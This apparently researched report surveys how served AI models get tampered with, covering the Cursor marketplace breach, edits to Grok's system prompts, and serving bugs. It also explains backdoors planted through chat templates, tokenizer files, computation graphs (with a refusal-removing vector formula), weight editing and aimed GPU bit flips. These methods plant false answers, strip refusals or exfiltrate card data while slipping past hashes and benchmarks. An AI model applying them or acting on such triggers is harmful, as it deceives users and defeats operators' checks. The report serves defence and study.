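Notion's notice deals with the confidentiality of the chats. But until 3 November, ten days after an intruder ran code on Fireworks' development machines, some of Notion's users were getting answers from models on Fireworks' servers. Notion couldn't have checked those models by inspecting its own systems. It would have had to rely on Fireworks, or download the models that supposedly produced the answers and compare their behaviour with that of the models on Fireworks' servers. Notion protected future answers by moving its traffic elsewhere, but this doesn't show whether the earlier ones came from the right weights.

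### The altered extension at Cursor

The breach at Fireworks led, through Cursor, to altered software on people's machines. The intruder changed software rather than a model, but completed all the other steps, from getting write access to evading the checks.

Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area that the two companies used to share data, and the intruder obtained the key from Fireworks. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, which describes Cursor's incident report, explains that the key was read-only, so the intruder could only copy the files. Read-only access would usually limit the harm to exposure of the data.

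The files were records of users' coding sessions with Cursor's AI agents, mostly from 2025. Some contained credentials in plain text. The intruder used these to get into several of the online services that Cursor's staff use, and copied archived source code, support emails and credentials that customers had sent to the support team. At some point, the intruder also obtained an internal credential for publishing to Cursor's marketplace, where users get extensions for the editor.

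On 29 October, the intruder used it to place altered copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in the cache that supplies the marketplace. Cursor's users received them as an ordinary update. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reports that the extension was on the marketplace from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor estimated that it reached at most 5,000 users.

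Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes what researchers at Phorion, a security firm, found in the extension. The intruder had added code at the start of its main file and left the rest looking normal. As soon as the editor loaded the file, the added code installed a key that would let the intruder log in to the user's machine remotely. It also sent back the names of stored credentials, but not their values. The remote login wouldn't have worked on many Macs and Windows machines, because turning it on requires administrator rights that the extension lacked.

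Cursor reported that the intruder altered only Cursor's own cache, and that neither Anthropic's genuine extension nor Open VSX, a public marketplace that Cursor and similar editors rely on, was compromised. Earlier reports had placed the altered version on Open VSX.

The Claude model did not change. Like any front end, the extension could have altered questions or answers, but Phorion does not describe it doing so. For the people who installed it, the extension was arguably worse than a tampered model, because it could have given a stranger control of their computers.

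Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that Cursor said its production environment, app and official updates were not affected. Cursor has the evidence to say this about its own systems, but it also used Fireworks to train and run models, and it can only pass on what Fireworks tells it about those machines. Cursor moved its inference traffic away from Fireworks, as Notion did. The reports on Cursor's incident notice don't mention any check of the models that Fireworks had been serving for it.

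### How far each intruder got

| Step | Hugging Face | OpenAI's research systems | Fireworks AI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run code | On 41 dataset workers | On several machines | On development machines | Not reported; stolen credentials were enough |
| Obtain credentials | For clusters, cloud accounts, code and the private network | 956 secrets | Internal credentials and customers' secrets | Including one that could publish extensions |
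| Gain write access | To some user accounts, clusters and source code | To the image store and a cluster | Not reported for models or the deployment system | To the marketplace cache |
| Replace something | A draft code change that nobody merged | A trusted container image | Not reported | The Claude Code extension |
| Have it loaded | No | No evidence of it | Not reported | By up to 5,000 users |
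| Escape the checks | Not reached | Not reached | Not reported | For about eleven hours |

The agents at Hugging Face had much broader access than the intruder at Cursor but, as far as anyone has reported, changed nothing that users ran. The intruder at Cursor needed only one credential, because it gave write access to something that thousands of machines load automatically. The number of machines an intruder has entered is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has changed. It is more useful to know which accounts can publish a checkpoint or choose which one the servers load, and whether the intruder ever held credentials for one of them.

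None of the four columns lists a changed model. The evidence for that is fairly good for Hugging Face but thinner for Fireworks, where "not reported" means only that the company hasn't said. Outsiders have to judge by what the intruders probably wanted. Fireworks attributes the first breach to LLMjackers, who want access they can resell. According to Infobae, Wiz counted at least 14 developer platforms that reported incidents in the same few weeks. Stolen models are valuable too, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that extortion groups have been copying companies' models and threatening to publish them.

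Someone in either trade has little to gain from altering a model and would risk discovery by trying. But this also seemed true of coding extensions until the end of October, when an intruder with a key from Fireworks found a use for one.

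## Changing a model's answers without changing its weights

The intruder at Cursor changed what people ran without touching a model. Similarly, anyone who can edit the text and software around a model's weights can change the answers users read. If the company then compared the weights with a trusted copy (a checkpoint it knows to be unaltered), it would find no difference.

Most of the evidence comes from staff edits, ordinary bugs and researchers' experiments. It is good evidence of what such a change can do, but it reveals little about how often attackers make one.

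### System prompts

The system prompt is probably the easiest part to misuse, because editing it takes no knowledge of machine learning. In 2025, unauthorised edits twice changed the answers given by xAI's chatbot, Grok.

In February, users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt instructing the model to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without asking for confirmation. xAI removed the line once users pointed it out, and Nolan describes the episode as brief. According to The Decoder (2025), the line was among Grok's instructions for searching the web. An answer based on such a search would have looked normal because it didn't show which sources the model had skipped.

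The employee could evidently change the live prompt alone. An intruder who had stolen that employee's credentials could presumably have done the same.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone made the second edit, to the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. xAI's statement, quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, gives the time but not the wording of the edit, which it describes only as directing Grok to provide "a specific response on a political topic".

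People who asked Grok about unrelated topics then got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary and instead got claims about murdered white farmers. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. xAI explained the incident late the following day.

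The edit was easy to notice because it affected so many unrelated questions. A researcher who tested Grok told the Associated Press (via Newsday) that someone seemed to have hard-coded the response and mistakenly made it appear far too often. Without that mistake, perhaps only people who asked about South Africa would have seen the response, and they might have taken it for the model's ordinary view. The pattern was also easier to spot because Grok's replies on X are public, while users of a private chat app see only their own conversations.

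xAI didn't name the person responsible. Gizmodo suspected Musk but admitted that it had no proof. Reuters' *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025) reports that the change had bypassed the company's normal review process, which suggests someone with inside access. An outsider using an employee's account would fit that description too, although nothing published points to one.

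After the May edit, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to have staff monitor its answers around the clock. It also promised checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review.

Less than two months later, Grok began posting antisemitic replies. This time the cause was xAI's own update, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI traced the replies to a change in an "upstream code path", meaning code that runs before the model. xAI said the problem was independent of the underlying language model. The faulty code was active for 16 hours, according to the technology site Wccftech. xAI removed the old code and reorganised the system around it.

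Publishing Grok's system prompts had not exposed the problem. xAI partly blamed a sentence that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, but Willison, a software developer, couldn't find it in the history of the published prompts. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, so the public version could differ from the one its servers used. An intruder who edited the live prompt would have had no reason to update the public copy.

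Most companies gave outsiders even less to check. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their leading systems as of November 2025. Anthropic published prompts and logged changes to them, but left out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use.

### Documents and tool results

A system that looks things up for a model also gives it text written by strangers. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that summarises product reviews from a stored collection of web pages. An attacker has hidden a sentence in one of the pages, with an instruction to pay the page's creator and a claim that the user has authorised the payment.

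The attacker only needs to be able to edit a page that the system will collect, which may be on the attacker's own website. The attack affects people whose questions bring up that page. An intruder who can write to the whole collection has more options, such as replacing a trusted medical leaflet with one that gives the wrong dose, which the model would then repeat. Zhang and colleagues suggest logging a hash of each passage the system retrieves, so that investigators can spot an unexpected edit.

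Such changes also happen without an attack. Zhang and colleagues list an updated document index and changed settings among the ordinary reasons an application's behaviour drifts over time.

### Chat templates

The chat template also marks where the operator's instructions end and the user's message begins, using the format the model learned in training. Many templates use Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, so a template can treat some messages differently from others.

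Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, used this to build a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They worked with openly published models in GGUF, a format that packs the weights, the template and other settings into one file. Their change added fewer than ten lines to the template. Let T be the original template, m the conversation, τ the trigger phrase and π the attacker's hidden instruction. The altered template T′ then works as follows:

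- if the user's latest message contains τ, T′(m) = π followed by T(m);
- otherwise, T′(m) = T(m).

The hidden instruction goes before the operator's system prompt, where the model treats it as having the highest authority. Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the text the original template would have produced, so ordinary use does not reveal the backdoor.

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, the largest with 72 billion weights. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions: with the original or the altered template, and with or without the trigger phrase "please answer precisely". The hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers.

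With the original template and no trigger, average accuracy was about 90 per cent. Combining the altered template with the trigger phrase reduced it to 15 per cent, while either one alone changed it by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were also believable. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, a model that had correctly answered "priest" now answered "medical doctor".

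In another test, the template contained an instruction to insert an attacker's web address into answers when users asked for references. Models did so in about 90 per cent of cases when told to show the address openly, 81 per cent when told to put it in a hidden comment, and 67 per cent when told to encode it. None did so without the backdoor and its trigger.

The consequences can be worse when a model controls tools. Fogel and colleagues had a web-browsing agent buy two items from a mock shop. The labels "Card Number" and "CVV", which any checkout page would contain, triggered the template's backdoor. In all four trials, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the attacker's server, then completed the purchase as usual. In three other trials, where the task didn't involve a checkout, it sent nothing. Seven trials are too few to estimate a rate. On AgentDojo, a larger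 standard test of agents, the backdoor succeeded in 61 and 69 per cent of cases for two models but only 19 per cent for a third, which often either kept working on the user's task or ran out of room for its reasoning.

The attacker in this paper is an outsider who republishes a popular model with an altered template and waits for people to download it. This is a realistic route into a company that serves open models. Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered models to Hugging Face and then took them down. Hugging Face's security scans raised no warning because they check for malicious programs and unsafe file contents, and the altered template contained only ordinary conditions and text. The researchers informed Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes an app for running models, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out.

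A company that serves its own model would normally use its own template, so an intruder would have to gain write access to it. The experiments don't cover the largest commercial models, but there is no obvious reason to expect the backdoor to fail on them, because it relies on the model following instructions. Fogel and colleagues found that models that follow instructions more faithfully tended to be easier to exploit, though they don't claim to have shown causation.

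### Tokenizer files

A model works only with numbers, so a tokenizer converts text into numbered tokens before the model runs and converts the model's tokens back into text afterward. The tokenizer uses a file that lists which piece of text belongs to each number.

Suppose "safe" and "dangerous" are each a single token, and an intruder swaps their entries. A user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with her antibiotic. The tokenizer converts "safe" to the number that the model learned as "dangerous", so the model receives a question about whether the combination is dangerous. The model correctly replies that the combination isn't dangerous, and the tokenizer displays this as "it isn't safe".

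In 2026, the security company HiddenLayer drew attention to tokenizer files as a way to tamper with models. If an attacker swaps entries in the file, the model can answer correctly while the user reads the opposite. Unlike a hidden instruction, which a model may fail to follow, a swapped entry takes effect whenever the token comes up. Swapping a common word would therefore be easy to notice, because the wrong word would appear in many conversations. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have to pick a rarer piece of text, such as part of a web address.

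### The computation graph

A model applies its weights to an input through a series of operations, such as multiplications and additions. The computation graph lists these operations and their order. Some file formats, including the widely used ONNX, store the graph together with the weights. Anyone who can edit such a file can add operations without changing the existing weights.

In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) of HiddenLayer added a backdoor of this kind. They wanted a secret word to switch off a model's refusals, and they relied on earlier research that found a direction in a model's activations (the numbers passed from one layer to the next) that largely determines whether the model refuses a request.

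To find that direction, they ran 100 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones through the model and recorded the activations at each layer. They averaged each group and picked the layer where the two averages were furthest apart. If b is the average for harmless prompts at that layer and h the average for harmful ones, the vector they added to the graph is

v = α (b − h) / ‖b − h‖

The denominator is the distance between the two averages, so dividing by it gives the vector a length of one. The factor α, usually between 1 and 3, sets how strong the effect is.

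The added operations check the input for the secret word. If it is there, they remove it, use v to shift the activations in many of the model's layers, and leave a marker in the temporary cache so the effect continues as the model writes. If neither the word nor the marker is present, the activations pass through unchanged. Schulz and colleagues disguised the check as an ordinary multiplication, because an "if" step would stand out to someone reading the graph.

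They tested the backdoor on two small models using AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Without the backdoor, neither model complied with any of them. With it active, Phi-3 complied with 62 per cent and Llama 3.2 3B with 70 per cent. The backdoor slowed answers by about 1.2 per cent, or 5 milliseconds on top of 400, which a company would struggle to notice among ordinary variations in speed.

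This experiment is narrower than the one on templates, as it covers only two models and one kind of misbehaviour. Schulz and colleagues mention an earlier demonstration in which an edited graph made Phi-3 mini produce a fixed phrase on cue, so the method isn't limited to refusals. The method works only if the company serves its model from a file that contains the graph. If the operations are in ordinary program code, an intruder would have to edit that code instead.

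Someone can alter a template, tokenizer file or graph without changing any of the original weights. A hash of the weights alone would still match the one on record, and a number-by-number comparison would find no difference. These checks would also miss the vector in ShadowLogic, because it is a new constant in the graph and doesn't replace any weight. To catch these changes, a company also has to check the template, tokenizer file and graph.

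### Serving faults without an attacker

The bugs that spoiled some of Claude's answers in August and September 2025 are unusually well documented, because Anthropic published the cause of each.

| Fault | Requests affected | Introduced | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 0.8% of those to Sonnet 4 at first; 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | 5 August | 4 September, with the last platform finished on 18 September |
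| Unlikely tokens received high probabilities | No share published; Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | 25 August | 2 September |
| The sampler lost the most likely token | No share published; confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long conversations, of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced load between servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Because each user makes many requests, a fault that affects a small share of requests can reach a large share of users.

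The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally made the software give a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some people who asked questions in English got answers with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and others got code with obvious errors.

The sampling fault had a longer history. Claude's software calculated the probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to the more precise 32-bit form. As a result, two parts of the calculation could produce different most likely tokens, and the software sometimes dropped the most likely token from the options. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025, it corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, exposing another bug that the workaround had hidden.

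That bug was in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, partly depending on how many other requests the server was handling.

Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic opened an investigation late that month, more than three weeks after the first fault appeared, and corrected that fault 30 days after introducing it. The other two faults took roughly one to two and a half weeks to correct. On 12 September, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on its status page, that it had identified the causes.

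Anthropic's evaluations ran throughout but didn't detect the problem users were reporting. One reason Anthropic gives is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token may not spoil the final answer. The evaluations were also noisy, meaning their scores varied even when nothing was wrong. With 0.8 per cent of requests affected, a test sent through the same routes would lose at most 0.8 percentage points on average, even if every affected answer failed, and normal variation can easily hide a drop of that size.

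Privacy controls limited engineers' access to users' conversations, which made the faults harder to reproduce. The symptoms also differed between models and platforms, and the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

Odd answers alone don't prove an attack, though foreign characters in the middle of an answer might well have convinced a user that someone had hacked the model. In a similar case in August 2026, Grok sent people gibberish, mainly on its Grok Lite web platform. According to the OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, xAI called it a temporary bug and has since resolved it.

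But an intruder with write access to a router or sampler could deliberately cause the same kinds of fault. Anthropic took weeks to find problems that nobody was trying to hide. An intruder who altered only a small share of answers, and made the changes less obvious than stray Thai characters, might go unnoticed for longer.

### Flaws in serving software

A flaw in the serving software may let an intruder into the machines that run a model without an employee's credentials, as in the case of TorchServe.

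In 2025, Wiz reported a series of flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's program for serving models, that together could let someone without an account take control of a server. A flaw in vLLM, a popular open-source program for the same job, could let an attacker use a malicious video to run code on servers whose models accept images or video (CVE-2026-22778). The developers of both programs released corrected versions, but operators who haven't installed them remain exposed.

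Either flaw could let an intruder into the program that handles users' questions and the model's answers. The intruder could then add a hidden instruction to each prompt, change how the sampler picks tokens, or rewrite answers before they leave the server, all without changing the stored checkpoint.

The damage would at first be limited to the servers the intruder had taken over. To affect every user of a popular service, the intruder would have to attack each server in turn or gain write access to something all the servers load, such as a shared template or the container image with the serving software.

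No one is publicly known to have used the Triton flaws or CVE-2026-22778 to change a model's answers. This is only modest reassurance, because an operator who installed the fix and restarted the server could have erased the evidence without looking for it.

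## Altering the weights in storage and in memory

An intruder has to alter the model's weights to make a change that doesn't appear in any prompt, template or setting. They can edit either the stored checkpoint or the copy in a running server's memory.

### What write access to a checkpoint permits

A checkpoint is mostly a long list of numbers, divided into labelled blocks that show where in the model each number belongs. Unless the company has added a check of the contents, a server will load any numbers in blocks of the right size.

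The crudest change is to overwrite the file with random numbers, which engineers would soon notice. An intruder could also replace the model with another of the same design, such as an older version with weaker safety training.

Subtler changes usually require read access as well. The intruder can download the checkpoint, alter and test it until it behaves as intended, and then upload the result. The slow work would happen on other machines, so the company would see only a download and an upload.

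Training the downloaded model further can change its behaviour broadly, but it tends to affect unrelated answers and, for a large model, takes many GPUs. Model editing is a narrower method that calculates a change to a small part of the weights that will alter a particular answer.

### Rewriting a single fact

The best-known editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes a single matrix, which is a grid of weights that turns one list of numbers into another. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge.

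Suppose an intruder wants a model to place the Space Needle in Portland instead of Seattle. Each layer of the model contains a matrix W that works rather like a memory. As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains, the numbers that enter W act as a key, and the numbers that come out act as the value stored under that key. Let k be the key that reaches W when the model has just read "Space Needle". The value Wk leads the model to say "Seattle". ROME first searches for another value, t, that would lead it to say "Portland". It then replaces W with

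W′ = W + u rᵀ

where u is a column of numbers and rᵀ is a row of numbers, as *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) sets out in its own notation. Their product is a grid of the same size as W. Mathematicians call it a rank-one matrix because every row is a multiple of the same row.

For any input x, the edited matrix gives

W′x = Wx + (r · x) u

where r · x is a single number. If u = (t − Wk) / (r · k), then W′k = t, so the Space Needle's key now leads to Portland. Other inputs shift by (r · x) u, which is small when r · x is close to zero. ROME chooses r to keep that number small for typical inputs, so most other answers stay the same.

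In GPT-J, an openly published model with 6 billion weights, W has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns. That is about 67 million weights, or 1.1 per cent of the model. The edit changes nearly all of them slightly, but u and r together contain only 20,480 numbers.

The method edits one fact at a time and in one direction, which limits its use to an attacker. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Portland may still name it when someone asks for Seattle's best-known landmark, because the model stores the two statements separately. The 2022 paper also did not test numerical knowledge, so it doesn't show that the method would work on a fact such as the maximum dose of a drug.

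In July 2023, the French company Mithril Security used ROME to edit GPT-J in a demonstration called PoisonGPT. The edited model produced the false statement that Yuri Gagarin was the first person to walk on the Moon. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face under a misspelling of EleutherAI, the name of the group that made GPT-J. On ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 per cent.

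That figure is less impressive than it looks, since nobody would expect a false belief about the Moon to affect a test on hateful language. But it illustrates why ordinary benchmarks are poor at catching such edits. They average over many questions and are unlikely to include one about the altered fact.

BadEdit, which Li and colleagues published in 2024, used model editing to add a backdoor. Unlike ROME, which ties a new answer to a subject, BadEdit ties it to a trigger. It needed only 15 examples, succeeded in up to 100 per cent of triggered cases and left performance on ordinary inputs almost unchanged.

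### A backdoor in 0.019 per cent of the weights

Some newer models have a gated memory, a large table of learned values that the model uses as it processes text. The table is part of the model's weights, unlike the documents that an app looks up, and it suits this kind of attack particularly well. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), the group behind the chat-template backdoor, attacked this memory in *BADENGRAM*.

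Gated memory works in four steps:

1. The software uses the last few tokens to calculate addresses in the table.
2. It fetches the values stored there.
3. A further set of weights, called the fusion weights, transforms these values and calculates a gate, a number between 0 and 1.
4. The software multiplies the transformed values by the gate and adds the result to the model's ongoing calculation.

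The same phrase always leads to the same addresses, whatever text surrounds it. An attacker who picks an unusual phrase as a trigger can therefore count on the model fetching the same values each time.

The researchers trained the memory on pairs of inputs that differed only in whether they contained the trigger. The training rewarded the behaviour the attacker wanted when the trigger was present, and penalised any departure from the original model's answers when it was absent. They kept all the weights outside the memory fixed.

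The researchers first tried this on a tiny model with 14.2 million weights, whose task was to pick one of five tools. The backdoor worked on 96.6 per cent of inputs with the trigger and went off by mistake on 0.1 per cent of matching inputs without it. When the researchers forced the gates shut over the trigger phrase, the success rate fell to 0.32 per cent, even though the rest of the model could still read the phrase, so the backdoor did act through the memory. The altered values with the original gates still gave 95 per cent success, while the altered gates with the original values gave only 9 per cent. In this model, then, the values carried most of the backdoor and the gates let it through.

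The second target was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights that came out in August 2026. Here the researchers left the table unchanged and altered only the 32.8 million fusion weights, or 0.019 per cent of the model. They wanted the trigger to switch off the model's refusals, and they trained a separate version for each of two standard sets of harmful requests.

| | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
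|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original model, trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The percentages show how often the model gave a genuinely harmful answer. All the requests used wording designed to get around refusals, which helped the trigger, but the same wording almost never worked on the original model. The backdoor is much less reliable than the one in the tiny model, and a user who knew the trigger might have to try more than once.

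Fogel and colleagues also asked the AdvBench version 100 simple factual questions without the trigger. It answered 84 correctly, compared with 87 for the original. That gap could easily be chance, so a company that ran only this test would have no good reason to suspect the model.

The experiment assumes that the attacker can modify the checkpoint and that someone will load it. It doesn't address how an intruder would achieve both at a company that checks its files.

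### Changing a bit without permission

An intruder who controls the program that runs a model can write new weights straight into GPU memory. Another kind of attack can change weights there without permission to write to them.

Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. The cells leak, so the hardware refreshes them many times a second. They are arranged in rows, and each time a program reads a row, the rows next to it lose a little charge. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows so rapidly that a nearby cell loses its charge before the next refresh, and its bit flips from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. The operating system stops programs from writing to each other's memory, but the attacker's program can flip bits in another program's memory by accessing only its own.

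Researchers have known about Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to carry it out on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's A6000, in *GPUHammer*. They had to access a row of the card's memory at least 12,300 times within one refresh period (a few hundredths of a second) to flip a neighbouring bit.

### Why one bit can matter

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number. One bit holds the sign s, five hold the exponent e and ten hold the fraction m. The value is

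(−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

For the number 0.5, s is 0, e is 14 and m is 0. In binary, 14 is 01110. Flipping the first of these five bits gives 11110, or 30, and the value becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Flipping the last bit of the fraction instead would change 0.5 to about 0.5005.

The first exponent bit is 0 for every number between −2 and 2, which includes most weights. Flipping that bit to 1 multiplies nearly any such weight by 65,536. Each output of a layer is a sum of many products of weights and inputs, so one enormous weight can dominate the sum. Later layers then use the wrong result.

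Bfloat16, another common 16-bit format, has eight exponent bits, so the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and the next calculation may overflow. Some companies store weights as 8-bit whole numbers, which stay between −128 and 127 whichever bits are flipped.

In the GPUHammer experiment, the damage from a flipped bit depended heavily on its position within the weight. Lin and colleagues found eight bits they could flip in the four memory banks they tested on the A6000. They tried four of these bits on five image-recognition models, with up to 50 attempts per model to hit a damaging weight. Two of the bits lined up with the top exponent bit of a weight, and flipping either one reduced average accuracy from 71 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. The other two were in the fraction, and flipping them made almost no difference.

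In this experiment, the attacker's program and the victim's take turns on the same GPU. Some cloud services allow this to make better use of expensive hardware. The attacker must be able to run programs on the GPU, which someone typing into a chat app can't do.

Destroying a model's accuracy is a poor way to mislead its users, because they would notice at once. It is closer to an attack on availability, and the company can end it by reloading the weights.

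### Aimed bit flips in language models

Attackers can do more if they choose which bits to flip. In *PrisonBreak*, Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) looked for bits they could flip to stop a language model from refusing harmful requests while leaving its other abilities intact.

Their search chooses one bit at a time because two flips that help separately may not help together. It estimates which weights most affect refusals, tests individual bits in those weights, keeps the best flip that doesn't damage ordinary answers, and starts again from the altered model. For a model with 7 billion weights, the researchers cut the estimated search time on one GPU from 177 days to about nine.

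Flipping between 5 and 25 bits was enough to get harmful answers to 80 to 98 per cent of requests in ten open models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Larger models were no harder to break.

Coalson and colleagues then carried out the attack physically on an A6000, using the GPUHammer method. In the eight memory banks they tested, they found only ten bits they could flip, and the attack used two. The system moved idle models out of GPU memory and back, so the researchers could place a different weight on the same vulnerable bit each time. With 19 to 25 flips, five models complied with 69 to 91 per cent of harmful requests. Their accuracy on ordinary tests fell by 3.3 percentage points on average.

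One flip in the top exponent bit can ruin a model, but a model can also survive some 20 of them, because the effect depends on the size of the weight. A flip turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, but it turns a weight of 0.0001 into only about 6.6, which a large model can apparently tolerate.

Removing refusals mostly helps people who want harmful answers, but false answers are a greater worry for people with ordinary questions. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) tried to make models give chosen wrong answers to two questions about the first president of the United States and the highest mountain in the world, while answering everything else normally.

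The attack succeeded on three models of 8 to 14 billion weights. Depending on the number format, three or four bit flips made Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison and Mount Chimborazo. A version of DeepSeek-R1 needed seven flips, and Llama-3.1-8B needed 13 or 14. The 8-bit format gave little protection here, since the attack took nearly the same number of flips as in bfloat16.

Plausible lies took fewer bit flips than absurd ones. A single flip made Qwen3-8B name Harrison, the ninth president, as the first. Making it answer "Sakiko", a Japanese given name unrelated to the question, took eight. When the researchers sought absurd answers to both questions, the attack took 32 flips, and the model then scored 52 per cent on a reading test, compared with 76 per cent after the flips for the plausible answers. An attacker therefore has a technical reason to prefer a lie that users are likely to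 believe.

In Guo and colleagues' own comparison, Llama-3.1-8B in the 8-bit format scored 36 per cent on a test of trivia questions after their flips, and 61 per cent after PrisonBreak's flips, which had nothing to do with facts. Their attack seems to have damaged much more of this model's knowledge than the two answers it was meant to change, although they describe the side effects as minor.

The physical part of this experiment is also weaker than PrisonBreak's. It used ordinary computer memory, much of it an older type called DDR3, and no GPU memory. The main test machine had 8 gigabytes of memory, but a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes in bfloat16. The result is good evidence that a few bit flips can plant a false answer, but weaker evidence that anyone could do this to a commercial service.

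Other researchers have looked for new targets. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) applies bit flips to models that use tools and work through a task in several stages. *BlockJack* (2026) studies faults in the system that locates each conversation's data in the temporary cache, rather than faults in the weights. These faults could redirect one customer's lookups to another's data.

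Both PrisonBreak and TFL assume that the attacker knows the model's weights, which are needed to choose which bits to flip. An open model's weights are public, but an attacker would probably have to steal a closed model's. Coalson and colleagues found that the weights of a closely related model may sometimes be enough. Flips chosen for an earlier training stage of Tulu3-8B, an open model, worked on 70 per cent of requests to the finished version, compared with 87 per cent for flips chosen for the finished version itself. When the two models had less in common, the rate fell below 20 per cent.

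### How far error-correcting memory helps

GPUHammer and PrisonBreak's physical attack both relied on the victim having switched off error-correcting code (ECC). ECC stores extra bits alongside the data and uses them to find errors. On cards like the A6000, it can correct one wrong bit in each group of 16 bytes and detect two. It therefore corrects a lone Rowhammer flip in a group before a program uses the data.

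ECC slowed machine-learning tasks by 3 to 10 per cent in tests by Lin and colleagues, and its extra bits use about 6.5 per cent of the memory. For these reasons it is off by default on many systems, but NVIDIA recommends turning it on as the main defence against these attacks.

Most of the same researchers later showed that this isn't always enough. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a way to hammer the memory far more intensely. On four NVIDIA workstation cards with ECC off, they produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in GPUHammer.

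With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall within the same 16 bytes. ECC detects a two-bit error but can't correct it, and the card stops working until someone resets it. On an A6000 with ECC on, this happened about once an hour. With three flips, the hardware can treat the error as a single wrong bit, flip a fourth bit that was correct, and pass on the damaged data without reporting an error.

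Lin and colleagues used such errors to take control of the whole machine, starting from an ordinary user's permissions. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and gaining the ability to read and write any memory then took less than two minutes. They didn't attack a language model, but an intruder with that much control could change the weights of any model on the machine directly, without further use of Rowhammer. ECC wouldn't detect the change, because the hardware calculates matching check bits for whatever a program writes.

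The largest data-centre GPUs, such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100, use a different kind of memory called HBM. GPUHammer produced no flips on an A100, and GPUThor produced none on the HBM cards it tested. This may be because of the attack patterns tried or error correction inside the memory chips, so later attacks could still produce flips. On current evidence, the risk is greatest for companies that run models on workstation cards and let strangers run programs on the same machines. Some of their customers can't turn on ECC; the cloud provider that supplied three of the four cards for the GPUThor tests didn't offer the option.

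A provider can also give each customer a whole GPU or a separate section of a GPU's memory. According to the GPUHammer paper, this prevents an attacker from getting close enough to another customer's weights to tamper with them in this way. It wouldn't necessarily prevent the takeover that GPUThor demonstrated, which doesn't require a second customer on the GPU.

### How long a change lasts

Changes in memory disappear when the server reloads an unaltered checkpoint, as Coalson and colleagues note of their attack. If the checkpoint itself has been altered, the server loads the bad weights at every restart. The researchers confirmed that, in the tiny gated-memory model, reloading the saved file reproduced the altered model's outputs exactly.

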